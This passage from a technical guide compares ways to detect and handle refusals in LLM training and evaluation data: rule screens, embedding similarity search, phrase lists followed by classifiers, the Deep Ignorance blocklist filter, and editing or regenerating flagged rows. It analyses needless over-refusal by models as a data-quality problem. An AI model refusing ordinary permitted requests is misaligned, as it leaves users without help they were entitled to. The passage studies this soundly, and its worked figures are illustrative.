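Before the annotators started, the researchers ran a rule-based screen over the text of the same 500 answers. The screen sorted the answers into clear refusals and likely mistakes, presumably by looking for a stated value. The last row below follows by subtraction.

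| Result of the screen | Answers | Contained an answer, according to the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Likely mistake | 138 | 123 |
| Clear refusal | 345 | 0 |
| Neither | 17 | 13 |

The rules found 123 of the judge's 136 errors (90%). Zahraei and colleagues then used them to screen all 218,901 answers that the judge had labelled refusals, and marked 79,818 (36.5%) as likely mistakes. Correcting these changed the results for two models far more than for the rest. For the small Arabic model Fanar, the extra refusals on sensitive questions fell from 20.5 percentage points to 1.9. Both models tended to write long, hedged answers that wandered off the question, so a small judge may be especially unreliable when the source model is long-winded.

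Such a screen works because valid answers to these questions have a fixed form, as they did in Mallari and colleagues' search for predictions. Rules that recognise a valid poem would be much harder to write. The check also covered only answers the judge had labelled refusals, so it does not estimate how many refusals the judge missed.

### Searching for refusals by similarity

Von Recum and colleagues used an embedding search to collect refusals from public datasets. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the search can find refusals that share no wording with a phrase list.

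1. Find some seed refusals by reading a small part of the data, with help from an LLM.
2. Compute an embedding for every row, including the request.
3. Average the embeddings of the known refusals to get one representative vector, *c*.
4. Compare every other row's embedding, *v*, with *c*, and keep the rows whose similarity is above a threshold. The measure is cosine similarity:

   similarity = (*v* · *c*) ÷ (|*v*| × |*c*|)

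5. Take the *n* most similar rows and have an LLM check whether each is a refusal.
6. Add the confirmed refusals to the known ones and return to step 3, for a fixed number of rounds.

The expensive model processes only *n* rows per round, so five rounds of 1,000 rows would total at most 5,000, however large the dataset is.

The search tends to find responses similar to its seeds. If all the seeds apologise, their average embedding lies close to other apologies. Because each embedding includes the request, seeds about weapons may also match useful answers about weapons. Averaging safety refusals with inability refusals could produce a vector close to neither, so searching for each kind separately might work better.

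The method may also miss refusals. Von Recum and colleagues' hand-labelled set includes 1,315 refusals from OpenOrca, while Glass and Miron's stricter estimate for the whole dataset was about 10,500. The researchers aimed to collect varied examples and stopped after a set number of rounds, so comparing these figures doesn't measure the method's recall. A developer could use the search to find seed examples for a classifier or new entries for a phrase list, but the remaining rows may still contain refusals.

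Embeddings can also help sort refusals by reason. Von Recum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them that matched the majority of annotators 52% of the time, about as often as the best LLM they tested and more often than a BERT classifier (37%). Classifying 100,000 answers this way would cost about 50 cents, compared with $1,000 for GPT-4o.

Many of the reported mix-ups were between neighbouring categories, such as missing context and limits of the training data. The classifier may therefore be better at separating "cannot" from "should not" than at telling individual categories apart, although the paper doesn't report that figure. The classifier was trained only on refusals, so another method has to find them first. Its training data was entirely in English.

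### A broad list followed by a classifier

In a two-stage filter, a phrase list selects candidates and a classifier then labels each one as a refusal or not. Suppose Minos checks the rows the HarmBench list flagged in the invented dataset of 100,000 rows and 2,000 refusals, with the error rates from natong19's test.

| | List only | List, then Minos | Minos on every row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows Minos reads | 0 | 4,828 | 100,000 |
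| Refusals removed | 1,128 | 1,082 | 1,919 |
| Refusals missed | 872 | 918 | 81 |
| Useful answers removed | 3,700 | 131 | 3,481 |
| Precision | 23% | 89% | 36% |
| Recall | 56% | 54% | 96% |

The classifier rescues nearly all of the false alarms. It can't recover any of the 872 missed refusals because it never reads them, and it loses another 46 by mistake. In general,

recall of the two stages = recall of the list × share of the flagged refusals that the classifier confirms

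so the result can never exceed the recall of the list.

The 89% precision is probably an overestimate. It assumes that Minos misclassifies the list's false alarms as rarely as ordinary answers, but Minos is more likely to mistake an answer for a refusal if it contains "I cannot". If Minos wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms, precision would drop to 59%.

With this design, the list can include entries such as "sorry" and "I don't", which are too broad to justify deleting a row but can flag it for Minos to check. If a broader list caught 90% of refusals and also flagged 30% of useful answers, Minos would classify 31,200 rows, and the filter would remove 1,727 refusals and about 1,040 useful answers. Recall would rise to 86%, while precision would fall to 62%.

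For a dataset of this size, the classifier costs little enough to run first. In the example, Minos flags about 5,400 of the 100,000 rows and would miss only 81 refusals. An LLM judge could check the flagged rows for about $54, at $10 per 1,000. A phrase list makes more sense as the first stage when there are many millions of rows or no suitable hardware for the classifier.

A filter can also use a match's position to decide whether to check it. In the first set that Kashif and colleagues audited, all 54 answers that opened with a listed phrase were refusals. The other 13 matches came later in the answer, and four of those were false alarms. A filter could accept opening matches as refusals and send only later ones to a classifier, though this would be risky with an entry such as "I'm sorry", which also opens condolences.

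*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reverse arrangement. The researchers picked phrases that were frequent in each model's answers and confirmed by hand that they signalled refusal. Any answer containing one counted as a refusal without further checks. This classified about 72% of the answers, and a second step sorted the rest into compliance, partial refusal and refusal. The second step can catch refusals the list missed. But this arrangement saves little work on ordinary instruction data, because almost every row goes on to the second step.

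### A measured case from pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed measurements of a two-stage filter. The filter removed biology text, not refusals, from pretraining data to keep a model from learning information that could help someone make a weapon.

An LLM extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers, and these were used to build a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Documents containing at least two terms on the blocklist went to the second stage, a fine-tuned ModernBERT. On test sets, the blocklist had a recall of about 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%.

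The researchers compared the blocklist alone with the blocklist plus ModernBERT on the annealing data, a final portion of higher-quality text. The blocklist flagged 9.36% of the documents. With ModernBERT checking those, the filter removed 4.96% of the total, so it kept nearly half of the flagged documents. It kept that many even with a very cautious threshold, which removed any document scoring above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

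Keeping these documents barely weakened the filter. On a multiple-choice test of the unwanted knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 52.8%, the one-stage model 39.9%, and the two-stage model 41.2%. On questions that models couldn't answer by guessing from the options alone, the two-stage model scored slightly lower than the one-stage model (33.9% against 34.7%). The comparison covers only the last part of training, because both models' earlier pretraining data went through the same blocklist-only filter.

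Running both stages on all of the data would have added an estimated 0.83% to training compute. The researchers also replaced the removed annealing documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but ModernBERT had approved, which maintained the share of scientific text. A developer filtering refusals could likewise replace removed documents with flagged answers that a classifier has approved and that contain a careful warning, so that filtering doesn't reduce the share of medical or legal advice.

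The blocklist's 98% recall is unlikely to carry over to refusals, so the first stage is the weak point when filtering them. A paper on a virus almost has to name viruses and laboratory methods, but a model can decline a request without using any particular word. The HarmBench list found only 56% of the refusals in SPIKE-Bench.

### Keeping, editing or replacing a flagged row

Deletion is the simplest treatment, but it removes the request along with the answer. There are four main alternatives.

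If a complete answer follows a stock disclaimer, a program or an LLM can delete the disclaimer and keep the answer. For example, "As an AI I can't taste the result, but six minutes in boiling water gives a soft yolk" is just as useful without its first clause. *Chunky Post-Training* offers some support for editing, because a model trained without a stock closing phrase never used it.

Editing can also remove true statements. In Zahraei and colleagues' survey, some models admitted that they had no data and then gave an estimate. If editing removes that admission, a model trained on the row learns to present a guess as a fact. Developers should remove only statements that don't affect how much the user should trust the answer.

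The developer can regenerate the answer by sending the request to the same model or a different one, then run the new answer through the filter. This keeps the request in the training data and suits needless refusals, such as the one about blowing up a balloon. It requires another generation and another check, and answers from a different model reflect that model's habits. *ThinkSafe* found that safety answers from another model could weaken reasoning. Regeneration is a bad idea when the refusal was correct, because a model pressed to describe a missing photo may invent one. Repeated attempts at a harmful request may eventually produce a harmful answer, which the refusal filter would accept.

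Developers can move good refusals of harmful requests into a separate safety set for a person to review. They can add the refusals back later, along with full answers to harmless requests that sound like the harmful ones. This avoids an imbalance where the filter deletes the refusals but keeps the harmful answers. This option takes the most human time, although a category classifier can sort the rows first.

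**Cap the share.** The developer can keep some flagged rows and remove the rest, as Meta did with apologies. The calculation has to include the refusals that the filter missed. In the example, the list followed by Minos leaves 98,787 rows, of which 918 are refusals. That is already 0.93%, so a target of 0.5% is out of reach without a better detector. For a target of 1.5%, the developer can put back *x* refusals, where

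(918 + *x*) ÷ (98,787 + *x*) = 0.015

which gives about 570. Assuming that the unflagged rows contain no refusals would give about 1,500, more than the filter removed.

One dataset may need several treatments. For example, the answer about clearing a drain with caustic soda begins with a refusal and then gives the instructions. Removing its first sentence leaves a usable answer without the contradiction, which would satisfy both developers who disagreed about deleting the answer.

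### Choosing a method

The sizes below are rough, and "judge" means an LLM judge. Every option needs a hand-labelled sample from the actual data and separate thresholds for each language.

| Rows | Aim | Languages | Budget | How to find the rows | What to do with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | Any | Any the readers know | A few days of reading | Read every answer | Edit or delete individually |
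| About 100,000 | Discard failed generations | One | No GPU | Short answers with an apology | Regenerate, then delete if the new answer fails |
| About 100,000 | Remove statements about being an AI | One or two | No GPU | Narrow list for each language | Strip the statement and keep the answer |
| About 100,000 | Remove every refusal | English | One GPU and about $50 for a judge | Classifier on every row, then a judge on the flagged rows | Delete |
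| About 100,000 | Remove every refusal | English and Chinese | One GPU and a fluent reader of each language | Multilingual classifier plus both lists, then a judge | Delete, after checking a sample in each language |
| About 100,000 | Replace inherited safety refusals | English | One GPU and a reviewer | WildGuard on every row | Move good refusals to a safety set, and delete contradictory refusals and harmful answers |
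| Many millions | Remove most refusals cheaply | English | Limited GPU time | Broad list, then a small classifier | Delete, and report the list's recall |
| Many millions | Remove safety refusals but keep honest limits | English | Several GPUs | Classifier on every row, then sorting by category | Keep "cannot" refusals, and cap or review the others |
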